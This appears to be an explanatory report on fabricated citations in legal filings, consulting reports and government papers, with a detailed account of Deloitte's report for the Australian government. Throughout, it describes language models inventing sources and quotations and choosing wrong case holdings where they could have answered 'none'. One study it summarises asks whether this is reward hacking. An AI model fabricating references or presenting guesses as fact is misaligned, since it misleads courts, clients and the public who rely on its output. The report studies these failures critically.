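# Fabricated citations in consulting, legal and government reports, and who answers for them

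## How does an invented source get into a finished document?

A fabricated citation refers to a work, court case or passage that does not exist. People rarely made up sources before computers could do it for them, but it did happen. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a made-up citation that came before a US federal court in 2009. Since 2023, invented sources have appeared in consultants' reports, court filings, judges' orders and government policy papers. Typically, somebody had drafted the document with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and nobody had looked the sources up. American appellate courts now respond with fines, orders to pay fees and referrals to the bar, the body that licenses lawyers (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*).

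Citations let readers trace a claim to its source, but few readers check more than a handful. A judge reading a brief mostly assumes the cases in it are real and considers whether they apply. A client who has paid for a policy study treats its footnotes in much the same way. This trust worked tolerably well when a convincing fake took effort to make. A language model can produce a perfectly formatted one in seconds, without anyone intending it. Fabricated citations are one kind of hallucination, the term researchers use for false content that a model presents as fact.

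### How a language model writes a reference

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes how likely each possible token is to follow the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probabilities come from training on an enormous body of writing, including reference lists, and the procedure has no step for looking anything up.

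Suppose someone asks a model for a journal article on falls among hospital patients. The model produces a surname common in nursing research, a typical title, a journal that publishes on falls, a recent year, a volume number that fits the year and a plausible page range. Each detail is a good guess given the ones before it. If the model learned a particular article's details well enough in training, the guesses produce a correct reference to it. Otherwise, they produce a reference that looks just as good, but the article doesn't exist.

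Models get some parts of a reference right more often than others. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply references missing from medical texts, then examined the 7,581 answers that named a real paper and gave a working catalogue number for it. The journal was right in 97.1% of these answers and the year in 95.8%, but the full list of authors was right in only about half. When the list was wrong, the model had usually named the first author correctly and made up the rest. A likely reason is that the first author's name appears whenever someone cites the paper as "Smith et al.", while later authors' names rarely appear outside the full record.

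Language models are similarly weak on exact facts in law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, scored free-text answers from 15 models on a scale from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.51 when they had to distinguish two legal concepts and 0.24 when they had to say which judge had decided a case. A fluent discussion of the law is therefore poor evidence that it names the right ruling.

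Training discourages models from replying that they have no source. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual scoring of models gives credit for a right answer and none for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that expresses uncertainty. Demir builds on this work.

### Four kinds of false reference

The simplest kind of fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist. In a Nevada case, a litigant without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". Liu and colleagues, who collected this and other examples from court filings, report that no such case exists. An existence check, which means looking up a source to confirm that it is real, exposes the error.

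Checking that a source exists does not expose a false quotation from it. In a Colorado suit against the video-game company Take-Two, the plaintiff quoted a sentence about courts' power to police themselves from *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision. The decision exists, but the quoted words are not in it, so this also counts as a fabricated citation.

A misattributed citation, by contrast, refers to a real source but gives wrong details or does not support the writer's claim. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, one model gave the exact title of a published study of fat tissue and heart disease, but with a catalogue number that belongs to a paper on orthodontics. Liu and colleagues describe an unsupported citation in a Pennsylvania filing, where a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* as requiring a plaintiff to show the precise defamatory content of a statement and where it came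 from. The case is real but contains nothing on that point. Finding an unsupported citation takes a support check, in which somebody opens the source and reads it against the claim.

The line between a garbled real reference and an invented one is partly a matter of convention, so error rates from studies that use different conventions can't be compared directly. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) treats a wrong year as a slip but counts a real title listed under another paper's authors as a fabrication, because no such work exists. Topaz and colleagues would classify the same reference as a real paper with the wrong authors, as long as its catalogue number worked.

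### Three ways in

The most direct route is to ask a model for sources. Naboulsi tested the effect of this request by putting 900 questions on case law, science and medicine to twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. All twelve are older and weaker than the current leaders. Nine had received the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. These nine gave at least one false citation in an estimated 34% of answers when asked only the question, and in 74% when told to support the answer with at least two academic citations. The rise was smaller, from 32% to 57%, under the checking method that Naboulsi had registered in advance.

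Longer answers have more room for references, so Naboulsi also asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. The rate of false citations was then 28 points lower than when citations were requested, or 13 points lower on the registered method. The request itself therefore mattered, but it is less clear why. Training may have rewarded answers that look well supported. A scoring program that Naboulsi trained only on the surface features of citations gave the assistants' answers the higher score 86% of the time, largely because they contained more citations. But a model that was simply following instructions would behave the same way, and Naboulsi calls the training explanation possible but unproven.

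The second route is a request for a draft. Someone asks for a motion, a literature review or a chapter of a policy paper, and the model includes references because such documents have them. The person may never have thought of this as a request for sources. Liu and colleagues tested this situation with 92 prompts for legal documents like those in which courts had found hallucinated cases. Newer ChatGPT models put more citations into each document than older ones, and the cases they cited were less famous. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 for GPT-4o. Less obvious cases can make for a better argument, but they take longer to verify, and the reader has more citations to check.

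In the third route, a person supplies the references and asks the model to complete or tidy them. Deloitte used AI to complete references in a report for the Australian government. A person's note might read "Jones 2019, falls, nursing homes", while the house style requires every author, the volume, the pages and an identifier. The missing fields are often the ones models fill in badly, especially co-authors. The person also knows that the source is real, and so probably has less reason to check the finished entry closely.

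### What search and databases change

Many products now search the web or a legal database and add the results to the model's input before it answers. This technique, called retrieval, removes most of the need to guess. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models had to choose about ten references from a list of real papers. For each model, on average, no more than 1.2% of the citations failed to match a paper on the list.

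That is close to the best case, since the model had good records and only had to choose among them. A real search may miss the right source altogether, and Demir tested what models do then. The test used 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each citing a case, with the description of what that case had decided (the holding) blanked out. The model had to choose the right holding from a list. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and offered "none of these" as an answer. Six low-cost models still picked a holding in these passages, at rates from 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024). They ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger systems may do better. Even so, retrieval cannot fix this failure, because the candidates were all real and the models still picked the closest one.

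A model can also retrieve the right case and misreport it. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) uses the word "misgrounding" for citing real case law in support of an invented holding, and describes it as a frequent failure of legal AI systems that use retrieval when the query is complex. In the best-known measurement of such systems, published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues found that commercial legal research products, among them Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, gave false answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Those figures cover wrong statements of law as well as bad citations, and they are little guide to the same products today because they describe the 2024 versions. People have continued to rely on such tools without checking the output. Demir reports a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings conceded that some of the legal claims in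 them came straight from Westlaw's AI tool, unchecked.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a 2025 Columbia Journalism Review study, compared eight AI search engines and found that all of them were bad at citing news.

### How often models get references wrong

Newer models generally produce fewer false citations, but the improvement has not been steady. Liu and colleagues ran their 92 prompts through eight generations of ChatGPT, each of which had been the default for free accounts, and checked more than 8,000 citations against two case-law databases. About a quarter of the citations from GPT-3.5 were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, an increase too large to attribute to chance. These rates are lower limits, because the study counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match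 the volume and page. A citation to a real case counted as correct even if the case did not contain what it was cited for.

The series covers one company and stops in 2025. The best evidence on the models of late 2026 is *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which reran 50 well-known experiments on 20 models, the latest of them from September 2026. In one of those experiments, from 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a source, though some other models still did. Queen and Zou class the 2023 finding as expired, their term for an effect that has shrunk to a fifth of its former size or less.

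| Test | Models and conditions | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen and Zou | GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Write a short literature review | Fabricated citations rare |
| Topaz and colleagues | Five models first released in 2026, the newest in May; no web search | Supply the reference missing from a medical passage | 35.3% of answers fabricated, 31.8% right in every detail |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight default ChatGPT models, late 2023 to late 2025 | Draft a legal document | 1.23% to about 25% of case citations false; 6.57% for the newest |
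| Manrique and colleagues | 15 models; no internet access | Answer questions on Colombian law | 45.2% of citations to the wrong norm, 1.6% to one that does not exist |
| *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* | Real papers supplied | Choose about ten of them to cite | At most 1.2% of citations match no paper supplied |
| Demir | Six low-cost models; list of holdings supplied, right one removed | Pick the holding or answer "none" | Wrong holding picked in 38% to 86% of cases |

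Invented references were rare in one test and made up a third of the answers in another within the same year. Newer models explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from the task. In a literature review, the model chooses what to cite and can keep to works it learned well in training. Topaz and colleagues instead gave the model a passage with one reference missing and asked it to supply that reference. In 50 of their 69 passages, the original reference was itself fabricated, so there may have been no obvious paper to find. A consultant who pastes in a finished sentence and asks for a source to support it is setting a task much closer to this one.

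Claude Opus 4.8 refused to supply a reference in 52.1% of cases, on the ground that it could not give reliable details. Its share of fabrications, 10.2%, was the lowest of the 26 models, but about one in five of the answers it gave was still invented. Most of the other models almost never refused.

These tests also used carefully written questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) points out that legal benchmarks present the facts in order and leave out irrelevant details, as a lawyer would, while someone without a lawyer types in a long, muddled story. Lou and Shin think it plausible that hallucinations are more frequent with such prompts, which would make the published rates too low for people who represent themselves.

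The Colombian figures show how misleading it can be to count only invented sources. Manrique and colleagues examined 5,140 citations of laws and rulings. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% cited a real law or ruling that did not support the claim, and 1.6% cited one that does not exist. Checking only for existence would have caught about 80 bad citations and missed more than 2,300. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, while the weakest model got 23.1%. GPT-5.4 also classified the citations, so it may have favored its own answers. To test the classifications, a legal expert and two students marked a sample without knowing which model had written each answer. Their verdicts on bad citations agreed with GPT-5.4's in 91% of cases, and GPT-5.4 proved harsher on its own answers than on those of most other models.

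The ratio of 28 to one will not hold everywhere. Statutes consist of numbered articles, so a wrongly guessed number usually matches a real article about something else, whereas a wrongly guessed paper title matches nothing. In the medical test, invented papers outnumbered real ones with wrong details by roughly two to one across all 26 models, although Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the real papers supported the text. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a study of 100 hallucinated citations in conference papers, which found that 66 were complete inventions. That sample was drawn from references already identified as hallucinated, which favours the blatant ones.

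Finished documents contain many subtler errors that start from a real source. Demir cites a public tracker of court matters involving AI hallucinations, in which 933 of 2,203 entries concern a real authority cited for something it does not support. In a report that the consulting firm KPMG withdrew, 28 of 45 references used altered names of real organisations or articles, according to an audit described in InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026).

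### From the drafter to the public

Several people usually handle a document between the model's output and the outside reader. The drafter comes first, and is often the only one who knows which sentences a model wrote. Checking is also easiest at this stage, while the search results are still open and the drafter can delete a doubtful sentence.

The reviewer, who may be a senior colleague, an editor or an academic referee, receives a clean text in which real and invented references look alike. Even experts can miss the invented ones. *HALLMARK* (2026) recounts that the detection company GPTZero checked the 4,841 papers accepted at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and found fabricated citations in 53 of them. Reviewers who work on this technology had passed them all. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examined 111 million references in scientific papers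 and put the number of invented ones in 2025 at 146,932. Moderators and journal reviewers had stopped only a fraction of these.

A named person then signs off on the document and takes responsibility for it. In a large firm, this may be a partner who has read the argument but none of the sources. In a small practice, it is the drafter again. Self-represented litigants draft, review and sign their own documents, often without access to the commercial databases lawyers use to look up cases.

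A consultant's report goes to the client as a deliverable, a document the contract requires the consultant to hand over. A court filing goes to the opposing lawyers and the judge. Liu and colleagues observe that when the people who file have not checked their citations, the checking falls to opposing counsel, law clerks and judges, whom courts themselves consider badly placed to do it. Checking is also slow, because someone who cannot find a case must search further before concluding that it does not exist. Some lawyers who had to explain false citations to a court have said they lacked the time to check.

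The public is the last to read the document, which by then carries the name of a firm, a ministry or a journal. Topaz and colleagues describe a published paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

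## How many cases are known, and who finds them?

Court decisions are the only public record of fabricated citations good enough for counting cases. Judges explain their decisions in writing, and a judge who finds an invented case in a filing often mentions it. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches at HEC Paris, collects these decisions from around the world in a free online database. Robert reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) that the database held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026.

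Charlotin began collecting cases in April 2025, when he was teaching about the limits of language models and noticed how little data there was on hallucinations. He finds decisions through tips, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. Jukka Ruohonen analyzed 719 entries in *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) and cautioned that the details of the collection method were not public. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge what the searches miss.

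### What the database includes

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. An accusation from the other side does not normally qualify. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which a party alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it, which he calls a judgment call. The database leaves out false citations that had nothing to do with AI and those that no court discussed.

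An entry therefore doesn't show that a court punished anyone, or even that AI caused the error. In *Suday v. Suday*, a Texas appeals court could find almost none of the cases cited in a brief from a litigant without a lawyer. The court suggested that an AI tool was responsible, but it decided the appeal on its merits and added a warning about such tools. The database lists the tool in that case as "Implied". Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12 and counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, of which 466 listed the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

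Each entry is one decision, so a dispute that produces two decisions can appear twice, and a brief with one false case counts the same as a brief with twenty.

### Why the count keeps changing

The database listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Two weeks later it listed 712, and about 90% of the decisions had been written in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

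The number of known decisions from 2025 and earlier has grown since then. The tracker that Demir cited in October 2026 was almost certainly this one. It listed 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. That leaves 939 from earlier years, 227 more than Charlotin had found by late December 2025. Nearly all of the 227 must be decisions that judges had already written but he had not yet found. A decision can take months to reach a searchable collection, and some are found only when a reader sends them in.

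The biggest gap is probably in the US state courts. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared Charlotin's US cases in early June 2026 with the decisions that carried a warning about unverified citations on Lexis and Westlaw, the two main commercial US legal databases.

| Collection | Federal | State | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
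| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The federal figures are fairly close, but Charlotin had more than twice as many state decisions as Westlaw. Some of the difference may come from definitions. Still, state courts hear most American lawsuits, and anyone who counts their decisions seems to find only some of them. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) credits Oliver Roberts with a proposal to make courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office. That would give a more reliable count of sanctions, but not of the many cases that end with a warning or less.

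eDiscovery Today doubted that better detection explained the sharp rise in reported false citations in 2025, because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. Later data support this. After ten more months of collecting, the database held only 4 US entries involving lawyers from 2023 and 14 from 2024, compared with 207 from 2025, by Vaquill's count. The argument is weakened, however, because later searches can't recover false citations that judges in 2023 missed, or noticed and ignored, whereas judges today know what to look for.

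The number of new cases seems to have started falling in 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, which fits the tests in which recent models rarely invented sources. Fines may also have helped.

But the latest quarters are the least complete. The third-quarter figure would equal the first-quarter one if later finds raised it by 23%. The count for the years before 2026 rose by 32% after December 2025, but late finds had already been added to the third-quarter figure for more than seven weeks, so it will probably rise by less. The fourth quarter was on course for about 200 cases and would have to more than double to match the first. Some decline is therefore likely, but its size won't be clear until well into 2027. Part of the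 decline may also reflect a shift from invented cases to misattributed ones, which courts are less likely to notice.

### The cases nobody counts

A false citation enters Charlotin's database only if somebody notices it, the judge thinks it worth writing about, and Charlotin finds the decision. The judge is less likely to write about it if the parties settle or the lawyer quietly withdraws the brief. Nobody knows how many false citations are missed at each step.

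One entry shows that courts can miss hallucinations. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal court in Kansas warned the plaintiff without establishing whether the brief contained any. Charlotin ran his own citation-checking program on the brief and found at least two. Hardly anyone checks a brief this way after the judge has finished with it.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented US cases with the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, a rate of one in about 41,000. Clio says the true number of cases is almost certainly higher, since some bad citations get past both the opponent and the judge.

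The 40 million lawsuits are a poor basis for comparison as well. Many of them probably never produced a brief with case citations, and in many others nobody used AI. A more useful figure would be the share of AI-assisted filings that contain a false citation, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. Surveys give only a rough idea. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites one in which 96% of summer associates (law students who work at firms over the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That figure covers any use of AI at work and doesn't show how many briefs they draft with it.

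US entries involving lawyers rose from 207 for 2025 to 361 for 2026 by mid-October. This increase is hard to interpret without knowing how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers filed. They made fewer errors per brief if they filed three times as many in 2026, but more if they filed only slightly more briefs.

### Who files them

The United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases in the database in October 2026, or 68%. Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is particularly strong because information from American courts is easier to get, so the high share doesn't mean that American litigants are unusually careless.

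Matthew Lee, an English barrister, also tracks cases in the UK. He knew of two or three when he started writing about them in February 2025, and his tracker reached 100 entries in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Employment tribunals account for 24 of them and the High Court for 17. Lee also includes suspected and disputed cases, so his total isn't directly comparable with Charlotin's.

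Most of the people in these records are litigants without lawyers. By Vaquill's count, self-represented litigants appear in 885 of the US entries and lawyers in 587, a split of about 60 to 40. Lee provisionally attributes 64% of his UK entries to self-represented litigants and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Liu and colleagues report that the self-represented share has risen every year, but it has barely changed recently in Charlotin's US data. Counting only self-represented litigants and lawyers, it was 58% there in October 2025.

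The 2025 figure comes from *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford. The database does not record law firm size, so Pfefferkorn worked it out for the 114 US cases involving lawyers that were in the database at the time. She read the court orders to see whose filing was at fault, then looked up each firm on its website or in a directory. When a lawyer had no website, she sometimes had to guess from the firm's name that the lawyer worked alone.

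Some cases involved more than one firm, so she counted 129 firms and government offices in total. Of these, 65 were lawyers practicing alone and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, which together made up 90%. Only two firms, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyers at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

Pfefferkorn argues that tools that promise to save time appeal to lawyers in small practices because they have heavy caseloads and little support. That is plausible, but the 90% figure doesn't prove it. She also describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, and if such firms file most of the briefs, they will account for most of the errors even if they are no more careless than anyone else. The same goes for people without lawyers. Lee warns that his percentages describe only his collection,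 not how often each group makes mistakes.

### Who notices the errors

Bloomberg Government reports that opposing lawyers often point out false citations, while judges sometimes discover them on their own. Lawyers have good reason to look up the other side's cases, because an invented one can discredit the whole brief. Courts have also begun to order the offending side to pay for the time spent exposing it. *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the plaintiff's lawyer found that six cases in the defendant's opening brief did not exist. The defense admitted "a serious error" in its reply brief but cited more invented cases there. The appeal papers contained 23 invented cases in all.

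Opposing lawyers don't always check citations. One judge criticized an opposing lawyer for failing to report nonexistent cases before a hearing, writing that the court should not be "the last line of defense", according to an order quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the judges themselves found at least three apparently fictitious cases while preparing for oral argument. One of them asked the landowner's lawyer why that side had not raised the problem.

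How often each of them discovers a fabricated citation is unknown, because Charlotin's database does not record who found it. In many disputes where neither side has a lawyer, the judge is probably the only safeguard against fabricated citations.

Nobody appears to keep a comparable register for consulting and government reports. When a consulting firm corrects a report for a client, no judge describes the error in a public decision, so the known cases are the ones that made the news. Outsiders found several of the best-known cases. An academic at the University of Sydney spotted the errors in Deloitte's report for the Australian government, and reporters at the American news site NOTUS found the errors in a 2025 White House report on children's health.

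Companies that sell detection software also find fabricated citations. GPTZero, which found invented references in papers accepted at NeurIPS, offers a tool for detecting them. Such companies gain customers when the problem looks large, and they choose which documents to test and which results to publish. Still, anyone can easily check their claims about a particular reference by looking it up.

Their percentages need more care. Filevine, a legal software company, ran its own checker on 2,073 citations from court filings. The program flagged 38.2% of them for a lawyer to review and found at least one issue in every document, but the company rated only 8.4% of the citations as severe problems. Filevine had drawn the filings from a list of cases in which a judge had already identified possible AI errors, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary filings. Charlotin also has a product,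 a checking program that he offers to demonstrate, but he told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

Known cases probably make up a smaller share of all cases in consulting than in court filings. A court filing has an opponent who wants to find fault with it and a judge who has to rule on it. A policy report usually goes to a client who asked for it and may be keen to use it. It gets a hostile or expert reading only if it is public and its subject interests someone who knows the literature well enough to notice a title that a colleague never wrote. Readers are therefore more likely to discover errors in large firms' prominent government reports. A small consultancy's study of a town's parking policy could contain just as many invented sources without anyone noticing, and a confidential report may never have a reader outside the firm and its client.

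## What went wrong in Deloitte's report for the Australian government?

Deloitte's report on welfare penalties is probably the best-documented case of fabricated citations in consulting. The firm wrote it in 2025 about Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automatically penalises people on unemployment benefits, for example by pausing their payments. Two government departments later released letters and emails about the report under freedom of information law. These records show what people checked before publication and how Deloitte's explanation changed after a newspaper began asking questions.

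### Two separate uses of AI

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (the "employment department" below) hired Deloitte on December 23, 2024. According to CFO Dive, the government's procurement system originally listed the contract at about A$440,000, which Paoli (2025) put at US$290,000. Deloitte had to compare the code in the employment department's computer system with the law and policy behind it and deliver two documents. The first, a Statement of Assurance on how the system was working, was dated June 18, 2025. The second, a Final Report with options for improvement, was dated July 4.

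Deloitte described its use of AI in a letter of September 2, 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The firm had used AI for two unrelated jobs, one of which was analyzing the computer code. Deloitte had proposed this to the employment department, setting out the risks and precautions, and the department agreed after assessing the idea. The tools used a ChatGPT model and ran on the employment department's cloud account.

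At the end of the review, before Deloitte issued the documents, staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, for two editing tasks. They pasted in a summary of a court case and asked for a shorter version. They also gave the AI the full source list and the draft citations, and had it "complete and format citations" to match a style guide.

Deloitte attributed the false references to these editing tasks. Press accounts often blame the code analysis instead, partly because of what Deloitte chose to disclose in its corrected report.

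MyAssist ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Deloitte did not say which one handled the citations. This could make a large difference, since GPT-3.5 gave far more false citations than GPT-4o in tests by Liu and colleagues.

Deloitte also told the finance department that everyone on the team had been trained to use AI responsibly, including to check all output against the source materials. The firm wrote that staff had reviewed the output before using it, and had corrected some errors but missed others.

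### The last week before delivery

On Tuesday, July 1, an assistant director in the employment department emailed Deloitte a timetable for finishing the report. The department would send its comments by the end of Wednesday. Deloitte would deal with edits and formatting on Thursday, remove the "draft" watermark, and deliver the report on Friday. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released this email and much of the correspondence that followed.

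The email also listed twelve "initial formatting issues". Three concerned page numbers and nine were broken links. Three of the links led to a "page not found" message, and the other six had a stray space in the web address. Deloitte replied within the hour to confirm that it would date the report July 4.

With hindsight, a list of broken links looks like a missed warning, but it was a weak one at most. Stray spaces are ordinary typing or copying errors, and real web pages often move. The footnotes on the list also cited real sources. When employment department staff checked the report's references after publication, they marked every source behind these broken links as accurate. (The numbering seems not to have changed in between, since the pairs of footnotes that shared a link in the draft also share one in the final version.)

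The client's staff had checked whether the links in the nearly finished report opened. This was sensible, but it could not expose the invented books and articles, which had no links. Nobody on the client's side appears to have looked up the works themselves at this stage.

The rush to finish in July doesn't explain all the invented citations either. The later check covers a second, shorter set of footnotes, apparently from the Statement of Assurance, which Deloitte had dated June 18, nearly two weeks before the email. Footnote 2 in that set already cites one of the invented books.

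### The newspaper's questions

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed errors in the report within weeks of its publication, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). On August 22, the Australian Financial Review asked about four works the report cited, and Deloitte sent the employment department a list of corrected references that evening.

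| Cited in the Final Report | What exists | Deloitte's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Lisa Burton Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* (2021), in six footnotes | No such book | A 2021 book chapter by Crawford and two co-authors on machines and law |
| Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion* (2021) | No such book | *Interpreting Executive Power* (2020), which Crawford co-edited |
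| Carolyn Adams, a 2012 article on lessons from the social security system | No such article | A 2014 article by Adams on the information commissioner's office, plus a 2008 article by two other writers |
| Terry Carney, "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State" (2024) | A 2024 article by Carney in the same journal, with a different title | The real title |

Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, confirmed to the newspaper that she had written neither book. She had published blog posts with similar titles, and a 2017 book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*.

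If the AI had only garbled real references, each correction should resemble the false reference it replaced. Carney's does, because only the title was wrong and the journal, year, volume and issue were right. Crawford's chapter has the same year and publisher as the invented book, so a model could have started from an incomplete note about the chapter and guessed the rest. But the report cited pages from 45 to 125 of the book, and few chapters are that long, so at least some of the page numbers were probably invented too.

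The Adams correction is harder to explain this way. It shares little more than her name with the false reference, which had a different year, journal and subject. Deloitte also put "Cf" (compare) in front of it and added the article by two other writers. Deloitte seems more likely to have searched for something to fit the sentence than to have recovered a source its writers had used.

Correcting the title did not fix a second problem with the Carney reference. The report cited the article to support building the welfare system's software from separate modules. The newspaper pointed out that Carney had argued against "excessive restricted conditionality", meaning overly rigid conditions on receiving benefits. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic in nature and in our view misguided", and argued that a modular system could leave more room for human judgment and individual treatment.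 That may well be right, but it is Deloitte's argument, and a reader who saw the footnote would have thought Carney had made it.

### Deloitte's first answers

Deloitte initially played the errors down. That afternoon it sent the employment department a draft press statement for approval, which said that "the content of each article referenced is accurate" and that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". This was wrong, because two of the books and one of the articles did not exist. An official replied fifteen minutes later that she could not comment on or approve a statement that rested on Deloitte's own assurances.

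In its letter that evening, Deloitte wrote that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list and did not affect the report's content. It apologized for "any inconvenience caused".

The newspaper's next questions, on August 27, were about a quotation in the report itself, from a summary of *Amato v Commonwealth*. This was a leading case about "robo-debt", an earlier scheme in which the government used automated calculations to claim money back from people on welfare. Deloitte had quoted a "Justice Davis" as ruling that a decision-maker must be satisfied on the evidence that a debt is owed. The judge's name was Davies, and her orders contained neither that passage nor paragraphs 25 and 26, which the report gave as its source. A second quotation was real but came from a different paragraph from the one cited. The case number that the report gave in three places belonged to an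 unrelated migration case.

The false quotation was arguably the most serious error, because it concerned the legal limits on automated welfare decisions, and Deloitte's job was to compare an automated welfare system with the law. It also showed that the errors went beyond the footnotes. The AI had shortened the summary of this case, so it may have turned a paraphrase into a quotation, but nobody can tell without the earlier summary.

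A deputy secretary of the employment department then asked Deloitte to fully review every reference and quotation. She wanted "personal assurance" that the firm would verify the corrected report before delivering it.

### The client checks every reference

Staff at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations also checked the references. Their list, which the department released with the emails, has about 140 entries for the Final Report. They marked about a third "Review required". For around 20 of these entries, they could not find the work or noted that it did not exist.

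One missing work was a software study attributed to Björn Regnell, a professor in Sweden. Another was a speech attributed to a "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry". Staff found a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes, so the name seems to combine two people's names. Other errors were smaller. The report swapped the first names of two accounting researchers, left out a co-author, and gave the wrong number for a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies.

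Most of the sources marked accurate have a link beside them, which suggests that staff found them through ordinary online searches. Deloitte could have run the same existence check before July 4. The check required no legal training or access to the firm's working papers.

The reference list also contained traces of AI use. Two web addresses ended with the name of a government site repeated several times, with a plus sign and a number between repetitions. The pattern resembles the source labels ChatGPT adds to answers based on web searches, which fits Deloitte's account that its staff used ChatGPT on the citations. Employment department staff marked one of the two footnotes with these addresses as accurate.

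They were also inconsistent elsewhere, flagging the wrong Ombudsman report number in some footnotes but not in others. Their notes deal almost entirely with whether sources existed and whether their details were right. They noted that they could not find Carney's article under its false title, but did not comment on what Carney had argued. Checking whether the sources supported the report's claims would have meant reading the articles, which takes much longer.

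### Who knew that AI was the cause?

The finance department, which manages the list of approved suppliers through which Deloitte had won the contract, wanted to know what had happened. In a letter to the department on September 2, Deloitte confirmed that AI tools had produced the false citations. Deloitte also said it had told the employment department about "the nature and cause of the errors", but the employment department disputed this.

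Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary of the employment department, objected in a letter dated September 8. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released the letter in a second set of documents. Rishniw wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologized immediately but had described the problem as poorly transcribed citations, and that "at no point" had they told the employment department that AI was the cause. She asked Deloitte to correct its statement to the finance department in writing.

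The released documents support Rishniw. Deloitte did not mention AI in its emails of August 22 or in its letter that evening. The two sides also spoke by phone, so the documents alone don't settle the matter. But Deloitte later corrected the claim, as the Australian Financial Review (2025) reported in November.

The client needed to know the cause of the errors to decide what to ask for. If staff had only miscopied four titles, correcting those four would have been enough. If they had run all the citations through a tool that made some of them up, every reference was suspect, as was any other text the tool had handled. On August 22 Deloitte offered corrections for the four works the newspaper had asked about. The wider review started later and found more errors.

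### The refund and the apology

Rishniw's letter also demanded the return of the final instalment under the contract, A$97,587.11 including tax. Her first ground was that the payment was for a Final Report that met professional standards, and the one Deloitte delivered had problems. Her second was that Deloitte had acknowledged that staff had not followed its internal policy on telling clients about the use of AI.

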